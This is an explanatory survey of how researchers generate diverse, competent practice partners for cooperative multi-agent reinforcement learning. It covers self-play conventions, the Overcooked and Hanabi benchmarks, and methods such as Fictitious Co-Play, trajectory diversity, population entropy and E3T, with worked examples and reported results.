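# Generating Diverse and Competent Agents as Training Partners

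## Why an agent needs varied partners to learn cooperation

Partner generation is the automatic production of artificial teammates, with which an AI agent practises a cooperative task before it meets teammates it does not know. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It is needed when the eventual teammates cannot practise together beforehand, as when self-driving cars from rival firms meet at a junction, a household robot starts work beside its new owner, or two coding assistants built on different companies' language models edit the same program. Researchers write programs to produce practice teammates, rather than relying on real people, because human play is laborious and expensive to collect, as Strouse and colleagues (2021) point out in *Collaborating with Humans without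 Human Data*.

### Terms

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The return is the total reward a team collects in one episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Designers usually discount later rewards, so a team that earns r_t at each step t has a return equal to the sum of γ^t · r_t, with γ between 0 and 1. In a fully cooperative task, both agents receive the same reward, so a single number describes how well a pair does. V(a, b) denotes the average return that policies a and b earn together.

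The learner is the agent being trained. Its partners are the generated agents it practises with, and the population is the full set of partners.

In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself or the teammate it trained with, while in cross-play it plays with an agent it did not train with. To measure cross-play, researchers run the same training procedure twice with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), producing the pairs (a1, a2) and (b1, b2). They then swap teammates and average V(a1, b2) and V(b1, a2).

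The best response to a partner b is the policy a that maximizes V(a, b), and that maximum value is b's competence. A competent partner may therefore fail with nearly all policies, as long as it can succeed with at least one.

### The two-door game

Two agents stand in a room with two doors. Each picks a door without seeing the other's pick. Both earn 1 if they pick the same door and 0 otherwise.

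Let p be the probability that the first agent goes left and q the probability that the second does. Their expected score is then V = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which changes at the rate 2q − 1 as p rises. This rate is positive when the second agent goes left more than half the time and negative when it goes left less than half the time, so learning pushes each agent towards the door the other already favours. Training begins from random settings, so there is some accidental lean at the start, and it grows until both agents always take the same door and self-play reaches a perfect score of 1.

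If training is repeated with a new seed, the agents are as likely to end up at the right-hand door as the left. Agents from different runs match with probability one half, so the expected cross-play return is 0.5, the same as if they chose doors at random. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give the same example in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, using robots on a collision course. Each self-play run teaches the robots to swerve either left or right, at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. A convention is an arbitrary but workable arrangement of this kind.

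Now suppose the pair plays ten rounds in a row, and each agent sees the other's door after every round. An agent that learned in self-play always to go left still scores 10 with a left-door partner and 0 with a right-door partner, an average of 5. It never learned to use what it sees, because its teammate in training always went left and watching never raised its score. If a learner instead trains with equal numbers of left-door and right-door partners, watching can raise its score. Its best policy is to guess in the first round and copy the partner's door from then on, which scores 9.5 out of 10 on average. This improvement requires both varied partners and the chance to watch them, since in the single-round version even a learner trained with both kinds of partner cannot average more than 0.5.

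*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid, with green squares equally far from both, and earn a reward when they enter different green squares. Agents trained in self-play settled on which one goes up and which goes down, and failed when paired with agents from other training runs. A learner trained with a varied population did better with new partners on the same grid.

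Language models can have this problem too, even though they have read a great deal about coordination and can reason about it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a small signalling game. One player sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off without losing points. The other sees only the light and guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. The first player can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees the team a score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took a lit light to mean a dog, and both described their choice as the natural one. When different models played together, they scored well below the guaranteed 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe option. Greater ability did not reliably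 help. Extra reasoning made Claude Opus 5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

### Why self-play is enough in many competitive games

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but it fails in the two-door game because the payoffs are different. Suppose the game were zero-sum, so that one agent, the seeker, won a point when the doors matched and the other, the hider, won that point when they differed. If the hider favored the left door, it would lose points once the seeker did the same. The hider would then shift right, the seeker would follow, and the cycle would repeat. Each agent would face the whole range of opposing play without anyone having to supply it. According to Jha and colleagues, agents in such games keep gaining by exploiting their opponents, which gives training a continuous supply of new experience.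 In a cooperative game with several equally good solutions, that supply stops once the pair finds one of them, because neither agent gains by trying another alone.

Strangers are also less dangerous as opponents than as partners. By the minimax theorem, each side in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees it a certain value whatever the opponent does (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020, *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*). For the seeker and the hider, that strategy is a coin toss. In principle, neither side needs to adapt to the other, and a mistake by the opponent can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts competition with cooperation using two small game trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for a payoff of 3, but the human blunders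 and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent plans for 8, but the human blunders and both get 1.

Self-play does not always converge in zero-sum games. The seeker and the hider keep adapting to each other, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that in such games the latest policy keeps cycling while the average over time converges, so the final policy alone is the wrong one to keep. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits the proof of convergence to zero-sum games in which both players see everything. The guarantee also fails with three or more players, since two of them can team up against the third. Still, two-player zero-sum self-play produces varied opponents on its own, whereas in cooperative games the designer has to create varied partners deliberately.

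### Generate, then train

Most methods do this in two stages. The designer first generates a population of partners, then trains a learner as a best response to the whole population, as described in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026). The learner's policy a should maximise the average of V(a, b) over partners b drawn from the population.

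The partners usually stay fixed during the second stage, which preserves their variety. If left-door and right-door partners kept learning alongside the learner, they could all end up choosing the same door. In *PopGen* (2026), the training algorithm updates only the learner. It samples partners more often if the learner does badly with them, so that easy partners don't displace hard ones in training.

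Strouse and colleagues call producing a diverse set of training partners the crux of the problem. This may slightly overstate the importance of the partners, since a learner can fail to benefit from a good population. Ni and colleagues warn that a single policy trained with every partner may settle on a fixed strategy that works tolerably with each but adapts to none. They tested this in a 16-round game in which one player signals a number from 1 to 4 with one of four actions and the other must work out the code. As the pool of signallers grew, the single learner fell behind a method that trains several specialists and chooses among them during play.

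### Two names for nearly the same problem

Papers on this subject describe their goal as ad hoc teamwork or as zero-shot coordination, often with little care about which.

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building an agent that can cooperate immediately with teammates it has never encountered. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) traces the formal challenge to Peter Stone and colleagues and lists its assumptions: the agents cannot coordinate beforehand, the learner does not control its teammates, and all share a common objective. The teammates must also be able to contribute to the task, but they can otherwise be anyone, including agents that do nothing to make cooperation easier.

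Zero-shot coordination began as a question about training methods. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several AI designers whose agents will have to work together in unknown tasks, and ask which learning procedure the designers should all adopt if they can agree on nothing else. Every agent has therefore been trained to work with unfamiliar partners. In the original form, the agents also have no time to learn about their partners and revise their policies during play.

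A game with ten levers shows that the two problems can have different answers. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, a different one in each run. In ad hoc teamwork, the best response to a population of such agents is also to pull one of the nine, which succeeds about one time in nine. But if all the designers reason about strangers, each can see that only the tenth lever differs from the rest, so their agents all pull it and score 0.9 every time.

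The same problem arises in the ten-round door game. A learner that copies its partner's last door does very well with partners that never change doors, but two copiers that start with different doors will swap doors every round and never match. A learner that keeps its door after a match and flips a coin to choose one after a miss scores about 9 with either kind of partner.

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) observes that zero-shot coordination originally meant testing an agent with partners trained by the same algorithm, and that later work added human players and partners trained by other algorithms, which brings it close to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all teammates receive identical rewards. Training a learner as a best response to a generated population is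 in substance ad hoc teamwork, even if a paper calls it something else.

### The test games

Overcooked is the most widely used test. Carroll and colleagues built it as a simplified version of a commercial video game. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it for 20 points. The five kitchens pose different difficulties. In Cramped Room the cooks keep bumping into each other, in Forced Coordination neither can finish a dish alone, and in Counter Circuit passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around. Self-play agents did very well together in these kitchens and much worse with a program that imitated human players.

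In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues published a widely available version and describe its rules in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Every agent and every item has a level, and agents standing next to an item can pick it up if their levels add up to at least the item's. In the most cooperative setting, every agent must help with every item, so the team has to converge on the same item without discussion. This is the same problem as in the two-door game, except that there are more options and the agents have to walk to them.

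Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, each of whom sees everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to build five coloured stacks from 1 up to 5, for at most 25 points. A player may spend one of a few hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. There are too few tokens to describe every card, so good teams rely on conventions that give hints extra meaning. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues found that agents scoring 20 or more in self-play scored far lower when paired with agents from other training runs (cross-play), some falling to about zero. Hu and colleagues measured an average of 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play for one strong method. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second".

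### What a generator has to deliver

Partners must differ in ways that call for different responses from the learner. Ten partners that reach the left-hand door by ten different paths look varied, but a learner trained with them still knows nothing about the right-hand door. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes the same problem in an Overcooked kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Partners trained for a high score all cook onions, each with its own habits. A learner trained with them then spoils the soup when it works with a person who dislikes onions and fetches tomatoes.

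Each partner must also be able to do the task. In the door game, a partner that tosses a coin every round is different from the other two, but no teammate can earn more than half the points with it. The learner has nothing to learn from a partner that stands in the middle of the room, because every response to it scores zero. A partner doesn't have to do the task in the best way, since the tomato cook is slow but still delivers soup. Most tasks offer far more ways to fail, including sabotaging the teammate, than to succeed, so a generator that searches only for difference finds mostly partners that fail.

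## Generating levels by rule and partners by training: the 2021 comparison

Video game developers long ago solved a version of this problem for levels. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) traces the practice to games such as *Rogue* (1980), which built a new dungeon each time someone played. In procedural generation, as developers call it, a program produces many varied instances from random or chosen inputs, so nobody has to design each one by hand. *Search-Based Procedural Content Generation* (Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues, 2011) describes how such a program expands a short description, sometimes only a random seed, into a much larger piece of content. The space game *Elite* (1984), for example, stored each planet as a few numbers and worked out its name, population and prices from them. The 2011 survey covers levels, quests, weapons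 and even rules, but excludes the behaviour of computer-controlled characters, which already had its own literature.

Ten years later, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested varied levels and varied partners in the same four games. They submitted the work in July 2021, when the subject was at an early stage. They generated the levels procedurally, but could get more partners only by training more agents.

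Of the four games, only Overcooked gives all players the same reward. In this version, the cooks make tomato soup, and each sees only the cells nearby. In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a grid to separate goals and lose a point for every collision. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples that regrow only while other apples remain nearby, so greedy picking ruins the harvest for everyone. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two play against each other.

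### How the level generator works

The Overcooked generator builds a kitchen in six steps:

1. Choose a width and a height, each between 4 and 9 cells.
2. Line the outer edge with counters.
3. Add a random number of counters inside, either as a block in the middle or scattered about.
4. For each of four kinds of equipment (cooking pot, tomato station, dish station, delivery station), turn one to three counters into that object.
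5. Put the two players in random free cells.
6. Check that both players can make tomato soup and deliver it.

The last step makes this what Togelius and colleagues call a generate-and-test method, because the program throws away any candidate that fails and makes another. The test takes little computation because the largest kitchen has only 81 cells. A program can mark every cell a cook can walk to, then check whether the marked cells touch a pot and each kind of station. A kitchen that passes may be awkward to work in, but it is possible to score in it.

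The generators for Traffic Navigation and Capture the Flag end with a similar check. The HarvestPatch generator has no check and simply places patches of apples a minimum distance apart, which always gives a layout the players can harvest.

In this half of the work, McKee and colleagues trained agents in self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated kitchen levels and tested them on 100 unseen levels. Agents trained on a single level scored 359.7 on it and 0.4 on the unseen levels. Placing a tomato in a pot earns 1 point, so these agents usually failed to do even that there. The score on unseen levels rose to 103.0 with 100 training levels and 274.0 with 10,000. The score on the training levels fell to 284.4 with 10,000 levels, about a fifth lower than with one.

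### How they varied the partners

For the second half, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 1, 2, 4 or 8 agents, and of 16 in Capture the Flag, on one level at a time. The training system drew the players for each episode at random from the population, and could draw the same agent twice. All the agents kept learning and served as each other's training partners, with no separate learner or fixed set of partners. The objective did not reward agents for being different. They attributed the differences that emerged to random starting settings and each agent's own exploration.

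Partners have to be trained, which limits how much variety they can provide. Each Overcooked agent trained for 3 billion steps, and an experiment took three days. The populations therefore stopped at 8 or 16 agents, while the number of levels, which were generated by rule, could grow ten-thousandfold.

### Measuring how differently the partners behave

To find out whether larger populations were really more varied, McKee and colleagues devised a measure they call expected action variation. They first play episodes within each population and collect a pool S of situations. They then put every agent in each of those situations many times, to estimate how often it picks each action. The difference between agents i and j is

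d(i, j) = average over s in S of ½ · Σ_a |π_i(a | s) − π_j(a | s)|,

where π_i(a | s) is the probability that agent i takes action a in situation s. The population's score is the average of d(i, j) over all pairs of different agents. It is 0 if all the agents behave alike and 1 if no two of them ever choose the same action. (The published pseudocode omits the ½, but without it the measure would run from 0 to 2 instead of the stated 0 to 1.)

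For example, two cooks might be compared in two situations. When carrying a tomato, one always steps left and the other always steps right, so the difference between them is ½ · (1 + 1) = 1. Beside a full pot, the first waits with probability 0.8 and walks away with probability 0.2, while the second does each with probability 0.5, so the difference is ½ · (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The pair's expected action variation is the average of these two values, 0.65.

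McKee and colleagues explain the measure as the probability that two randomly chosen agents will act differently in the same situation. This explanation is correct for agents that never randomize, but not in general. Two partners that both toss a coin in the two-door game score 0 because their probabilities are identical, but they pick different doors half the time.

In Overcooked, the measure rose from 0.15 with two agents to 0.36 with four and 0.54 with eight. The measure averages over pairs, so adding agents does not by itself raise the score. In HarvestPatch, the researchers also set the variety by hand, giving four agents different targets for how rewards should be spread across the group. This raised the score from 0.30 to 0.37, while giving all four the same target had no effect.

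### Results with unfamiliar players

The test was cross-play between populations that had trained separately on the same level. The table sets these results beside those for unseen levels.

| Game | Unseen levels: trained on 1 level → on 10,000 | Action variation in a population of 8 | Cross-play: population of 1 → of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.4 → 274.0 | 0.54 | 199.5 → 302.9 |
| HarvestPatch | 96.9 → 112.5 | 0.49 | 191.6 → 184.2 |
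| Traffic Navigation | 6.3 → 58.9 | 0.18 | 56.8 → 58.8 |
| Capture the Flag | 3.0 → 150.5 | 0.44 | 751 → 1,123 (Elo rating) |

In Overcooked, agents trained in populations of eight scored about 50% higher with unfamiliar partners than agents trained alone. More than half of that gain came from increasing the population from one agent to two. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 78 to 98 points, and the gain from one agent to eight was statistically significant but the gain from one to two was not.

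The small differences in HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation are indistinguishable from chance. In Capture the Flag, where teams from different populations played each other, agents from larger populations won more often and so earned higher Elo ratings (the scale used for chess players). Both members of each team came from the same population, so these ratings don't measure how well agents play with unfamiliar teammates. Overcooked is the only one of the four games in which a more varied population helped agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

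HarvestPatch is a difficult case for the diversity measure because its populations of eight were nearly as varied as those in Overcooked (0.49 against 0.54), yet the variety brought no benefit in cross-play. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can lead to the same outcome, which may be one reason. Another may be that picking apples seldom requires two players to follow the same convention, so an agent loses little by not knowing its neighbours' habits.

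The table does not establish that levels matter more than partners, because the range of levels was over a thousand times wider than the range of populations and an unseen kitchen was the harder test. Agents that had trained alone scored 199.5 with an unfamiliar partner in a kitchen they knew, but almost nothing with a copy of themselves in a new kitchen.

### What changes when the generated thing is an agent

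A small number of configuration variables defines a generated level. *DiscoGen* (2026), a recent generator of machine learning tasks, still defines levels and tasks this way. A policy has to specify an action for every situation the agent might meet. With 6 actions and only 10 situations, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, deterministic policies. A real kitchen has far more situations. Two cooks on 20 floor cells can stand in 380 arrangements, so even ignoring what they are carrying and what is in the pots, there are 6^380 deterministic policies, a number with 296 digits.

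Partners are harder to generate at random than kitchens because a smaller share of the random draws is usable. The number of possible kitchens is also very large. A 9-by-9 kitchen has 49 cells inside its outer counters, and leaving each one empty or filling it gives more than 500 trillion layouts. But the level generator's rules contain a person's knowledge of what makes a kitchen, such as counters round the edge and at least one pot, so many of the layouts it draws should be playable. Nearly all random policies are useless. Suppose the task needs an acceptable action in each of the 10 situations, and 2 of the 6 actions are acceptable each time. Then one policy in 59,049 can do the task. If only one action is acceptable each time, about one policy in 60 million can.

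Togelius and colleagues advise designers of generators to choose descriptions in which a small change usually makes a small change to the content. Their example is a maze, which a program can store as a full grid, a list of walls, a list of desired properties such as the number of rooms, or just a random seed. McKee and colleagues had no comparable description of a cook. They could not specify a partner that prefers the left-hand pot and gives way in corridors, and then generate a policy from that specification. A neural network's weights do determine an agent's behaviour, but weights drawn at random produce an incompetent agent.

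Generated partners are also harder to test than generated kitchens. A search of the grid shows whether soup can reach the delivery station, so no agent has to play in the kitchen. Measuring a partner's competence requires finding its best response first, which usually means another training run for each candidate. A high score proves that the partner can succeed with somebody, but a partner may score low only because the training failed.

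Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, give an extreme example: a partner that stands at the soup delivery point for the whole game. No teammate can score with it, although the kitchen passes every check. (Later methods that look for difficult partners have to rule out this kind of behaviour.)

Generating levels sometimes has this problem too. Searching the map cannot show whether a new board game is interesting. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* describes a board game generator that tested each candidate by having a program play it. This took a great deal of computation, but it produced *Yavalath*, a game good enough to sell. Generating partners is much closer to this computation-heavy kind of procedural generation than to generating kitchen layouts.

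A partner also keeps acting after the episode begins, while a kitchen's layout stays fixed. A partner that leaves tomatoes on every counter puts the learner in situations that would never arise with a tidy partner, and its next action may depend on what the learner has just done. A designer can inspect a kitchen in advance, but can't list the situations a partner will create without knowing who it will play with.

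Finally, differences between partners are harder to judge. Suppose a wall splits the kitchen, and the partner's side has two tomato stations at equal distances from a shared counter. One partner always uses the left station and another always uses the right. They walk in opposite directions for most of the game, so they score high on expected action variation, but the tomatoes arrive at the same rate and the learner should do the same thing with both. Two other partners might behave identically in nine situations out of ten, but in the tenth, when they meet the learner in a narrow gap, one waits and the other pushes through. Their score is only 0.1, yet the learner has to go forward with the first and step back for the second.

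Levels can also differ in irrelevant ways, as McKee and colleagues say of their own levels. This does less harm than irrelevant differences between partners, because levels take little compute to generate. If an agent learned nothing new from nine kitchens in ten, a set of 10,000 would still contain a thousand useful ones. With eight partners and three days of training, the same proportion would leave about one useful partner.

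### Is a fixed partner just part of the environment?

There is a formal objection to this whole contrast. If a partner's policy never changes, then from the learner's side it is one more rule about how the world responds, like the time a pot takes to boil. Knott and colleagues set out the argument. Let P(s′ | s, a, c) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the learner takes action a and the partner takes action c. Averaging over the partner's choices gives

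P_b(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c π_b(c | s) · P(s′ | s, a, c),

which mentions only the learner's action. The two-player game with partner b has become a one-player game. In the two-door game, the left-door partner simply turns the room into one where the left door pays 1 and the right door pays 0. On this view every new partner is a new environment, and a way of generating agents is already a way of generating environments.

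The mathematics is correct as long as the partner has stopped learning. If the partner remembers earlier moves, the state has to include its memory. Any single-agent learning algorithm can then search for a best response. When the partner changes from episode to episode, its policy becomes a hidden part of the state, which the learner can infer only by watching the partner, as in the ten-round door game.

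Researchers have built systems on this equivalence. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a 3D world, a set of goals and the policies of the other players, which the agent being trained faces as a single-player problem. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) makes test scenarios by adding an unfamiliar population of agents to a familiar physical setting. *MAESTRO* (2023) combines environment settings and the other players' policies in a single objective, and trains an agent to do well on the combination where it falls furthest short of the best possible play.

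But the equation only converts a given partner policy, π_b, into an environment, and gives no way to find that policy. Every policy yields a valid environment, even one that just stands at the delivery point, so sampling these environments at random is the same as sampling policies at random, and is just as unlikely to produce a competent partner.

Domain randomization, in which an agent trains in many simulations with different physical properties, shows most clearly how varying environments differs from varying partners. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* describes how OpenAI taught a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube by varying, among other things, the size of the simulated cube. The size eventually ranged from 5.47 to 6.13 centimetres, and any value in that range gives a usable cube. Knott and colleagues also describe a population of partners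 as domain randomization. That is formally correct, but someone must first find a quantity that changes how a partner cooperates while leaving it able to cook.

Even with a good set of partners, a designer must decide how often the learner trains with each one. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) found in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that this choice affects how well the learner copes with unfamiliar teammates. On cooking tasks, learners trained with a deliberately unfavourable mix of partners were more robust than those trained by self-play.

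Researchers who accept the equivalence still make levels and partners differently. Stooke and colleagues (2021) assembled their worlds from tiles, under rules that kept the playable areas connected, while each generation of trained agents supplied new policies for later agents to play against. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary kitchens and partners together, but they generate the kitchens procedurally and produce the partners through repeated self-play training.

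### An early call to augment partners

Researchers wanted a way to generate partners before the 2021 comparison. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) studied a game in which three agents must cover three landmarks, one each. Agents that trained together developed favourite landmarks. In one run, the third agent took the third landmark in 99% of the episodes where the team covered all three.

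The researchers then gave each agent two new partners that always went straight to fixed landmarks. They called them Sheldons, after a television character who insists on the same spot on the couch. When the Sheldons left the third agent its favourite landmark, the team covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes. When they left it one of the others, the team did so in only 5% or 2% of episodes. The agent could not adapt to the Sheldons, even though they were more reliable than its old teammates.

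Matiisen and colleagues drew a comparison with data augmentation, in which engineers enlarge a set of training images by cropping them or adding noise. They wrote that giving agents the widest variety of partners would require augmenting policies in the same way, but that it was "not clear how to achieve this in an automated and generalizable way". The journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), repeats the passage almost word for word, with a longer list of proposals and the same doubt.

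A Sheldon is easy to write by hand. With three landmarks there are only three Sheldons, and the journal version argues that testing an agent with every pair covers practically all reasonable partner behaviour in this game. Writing partners by hand works here because the researchers knew that the choice of landmark mattered. Cropping images works for a similar reason, since a person knows in advance that a cropped cat is still a cat. Nobody has a list of the changes that matter in a kitchen, where a small change to a competent cook's policy may make no difference to its teammate or may prevent the team from making any soup.

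They also tried the obvious automatic substitute, training several versions of each agent from different random starting points and mixing them during training. This raised the success rate among agents that had trained together from 55% to 61%. The success rate with Sheldons stayed at about 30%, because the extra versions had also come to favour particular landmarks.

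## Partners from random seeds, old checkpoints and added randomness

Retraining with new seeds helped the landmark agents of Matiisen and colleagues only a little. Three years later, Strouse and colleagues gained far more from the same idea in Overcooked by using 32 seeds, freezing the partners and keeping some that were only partly trained. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, is one of several from 2021 to 2023 that vary partners without specifying in advance how they should differ. Researchers now use these methods mainly as baselines for newer work.

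### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents in self-play, changing only the random seed. From each run they kept three checkpoints (saved copies of the agent): the untrained network, the copy whose score was closest to half the final score, and the final agent. They froze all 96 copies and trained a new agent with partners drawn from them at random, each equally likely. They called the method Fictitious Co-Play, after fictitious self-play, in which competitive agents train against their own past checkpoints.

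Different seeds give different conventions for the same reason that self-play runs end at different doors. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, two cooks can circulate clockwise or anticlockwise, and they block each other if they go in opposite directions. Agents from separate runs never train together, so nothing pushes them to choose the same direction. But new seeds only produce conventions that self-play finds, so if onion soup is always quicker to make, the agents from 32 seeds will all make onion soup.

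Checkpoints vary the partners' skill. An untrained agent acts at random, and a half-trained one scores about half as much as it eventually will. They require no extra training, since every run passes through these stages.

In this experiment, variety in the partners' skill mattered more than the number of seeds. Strouse and colleagues tested their learners with a human proxy, a network that imitates recorded human play. A learner trained with all the checkpoints delivered 10.6 soups per episode with the proxy, while one trained with only the 32 final agents delivered 4.7. A learner trained with just four seeds and all their checkpoints delivered 8.4, and using more than 32 seeds brought no clear gain.

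### The test with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of partners, four games in each of five kitchens, and earned 10 cents per dish. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred.

People delivered significantly more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play learner than with any of the three main comparison agents: a self-play agent (t = 12.3), an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together (t = 8.2), and an agent that had trained with an imitator of human play (t = 7.8). They also delivered more with it than with a version trained without the older checkpoints (t = 14.4). The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play learner, but by a smaller margin.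 Its lead over the agent trained with the imitator of human play was only just significant (p = 0.047), and in two of the kitchens some people preferred other partners.

An agent trained without human data therefore beat one trained with it, although the imitator had learned from only half of a set of five recorded games per kitchen.

The human participants stood still for most of each game. Fully trained self-play agents seldom do this, but the weaker checkpoints do, which may be why training with them helped the learner play with people. The learner also used both cooking pots almost equally, as people do, while the agents it was compared with mostly used one.

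### Rewarding partners for being different

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the differences between partners to luck. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, put them into the training objective. They train n partners b_1, …, b_n and a learner a together to maximise

Σ_i [V(a, b_i) + V(b_i, b_i)] + V(a, a) + α · JSD(b_1, …, b_n).

The V terms reward the learner and the partners for playing well with each other and with copies of themselves. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different the partners are, and α sets its weight.

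The Jensen–Shannon divergence depends on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. For action probabilities p(a), the entropy is H = −Σ_a p(a) · log₂ p(a), which is 0 bits for a certain choice and 1 bit for a fair coin. The divergence is the entropy of the partners' average policy minus the average of their individual entropies. In the two-door game, if one partner always goes left and the other always goes right, their average policy goes left half the time and has an entropy of 1 bit. Each partner's own entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. If both partners instead toss a fair coin, the average policy is the same, but each partner's entropy is 1 bit, so the divergence is 0.

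Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, use a simpler bonus. They wanted partners that were individually unpredictable and different from one another. The obvious measure of difference requires comparing every pair of partners, and it has no upper limit, so it could destabilise training. They therefore reward only the entropy of the population's average policy, π̄, which they call population entropy. Each partner trains in self-play and, for taking action a in situation s, receives the task reward plus a bonus of −α · log π̄(a | s), which is larger for actions that are rarer across the population.

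The following table applies both measures to pairs of partners in the two-door game.

| The two partners | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Population entropy | Average self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One always left, one always right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One left 90% of the time, one right 90% | 0.53 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Both toss a coin | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Population entropy gives the coin-tossers the same bonus as the two specialists. They differ only in task reward, so the specialists earn 1 + α in total and the coin-tossers 0.5 + α. Where random behaviour lowers the task reward only slightly, a partner can earn much of the bonus without learning a new convention.

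Figures from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this happened. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, population entropy rose from 0.99 with no bonus to 1.79 with the two largest bonuses they tried. The highest possible entropy for Overcooked's six actions is ln 6, or 1.79, so the population's average behaviour was as unpredictable as pressing keys at random. If each of the five partners always chose the same action in a given situation, they would choose at most five different actions between them, and the entropy could not exceed ln 5, or 1.61. Some of the variety must therefore have been noise in individual partners. In their video of a trained population, one cook throws an onion into a random spot.

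### What the two bonuses achieved

Lupu and colleagues tested Trajectory Diversity on a game in which one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table and the other picks a column. Ten combinations score the full 1 point. Eight are isolated, so row 5, for instance, scores in full only with column 5. The other two share column 1, which scores in full with either row 1 or row 2. With two partners, the objective rewards a pair that behave differently but both succeed with the same learner, which is possible only with rows 1 and 2 and column 1. Learners from 50 separate runs all found this solution and played perfectly with one another. Without the diversity term, learners scored barely above chance in cross-play.

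*TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reported a smaller gain in Hanabi. It started from agents trained with Other-Play, a method that uses a game's known symmetries to avoid arbitrary conventions. These agents already scored 23.65 out of 25 in cross-play. A learner trained with a pool of them scored 23.66, and adding the diversity term raised the score to 24.09.

Zhao and colleagues found that their learner beat both Trajectory Diversity and Fictitious Co-Play with a human proxy in all five standard kitchens, and that it did worse without the entropy bonus. With real people, its average score matched that of two people playing together. But they gave Fictitious Co-Play only 10 seeds, whereas Strouse and colleagues had found that scores rose with the number of seeds, up to 32. Zhao and colleagues used five for their own method and argued that it made better use of computing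 power. Timings in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on that argument. In one kitchen, training took 17.9 hours with the entropy bonus and 7.6 hours with Fictitious Co-Play.

### Adding noise to the learner's own policy

Yan and colleagues dispensed with the population altogether. In their method, E3T, the learner trains with a noisy copy of itself, whose policy is

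π_partner = ε · π_random + (1 − ε) · π_learner.

In E3T, the partner takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise does what the learner would do in its place. If ε is 0.5, half of its actions are random. Copying the learner makes the partner competent, while the random actions add variety. E3T also trains a second network to predict the partner's next action from its last five, and the learner uses this prediction to choose its own action.

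| Method | Hours to train in one kitchen | Average score with human proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5 | 65.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.6 | 71.7 |
| Maximum Entropy Population training | 17.9 | 89.7 |
| E3T | 1.9 | 114.1 |

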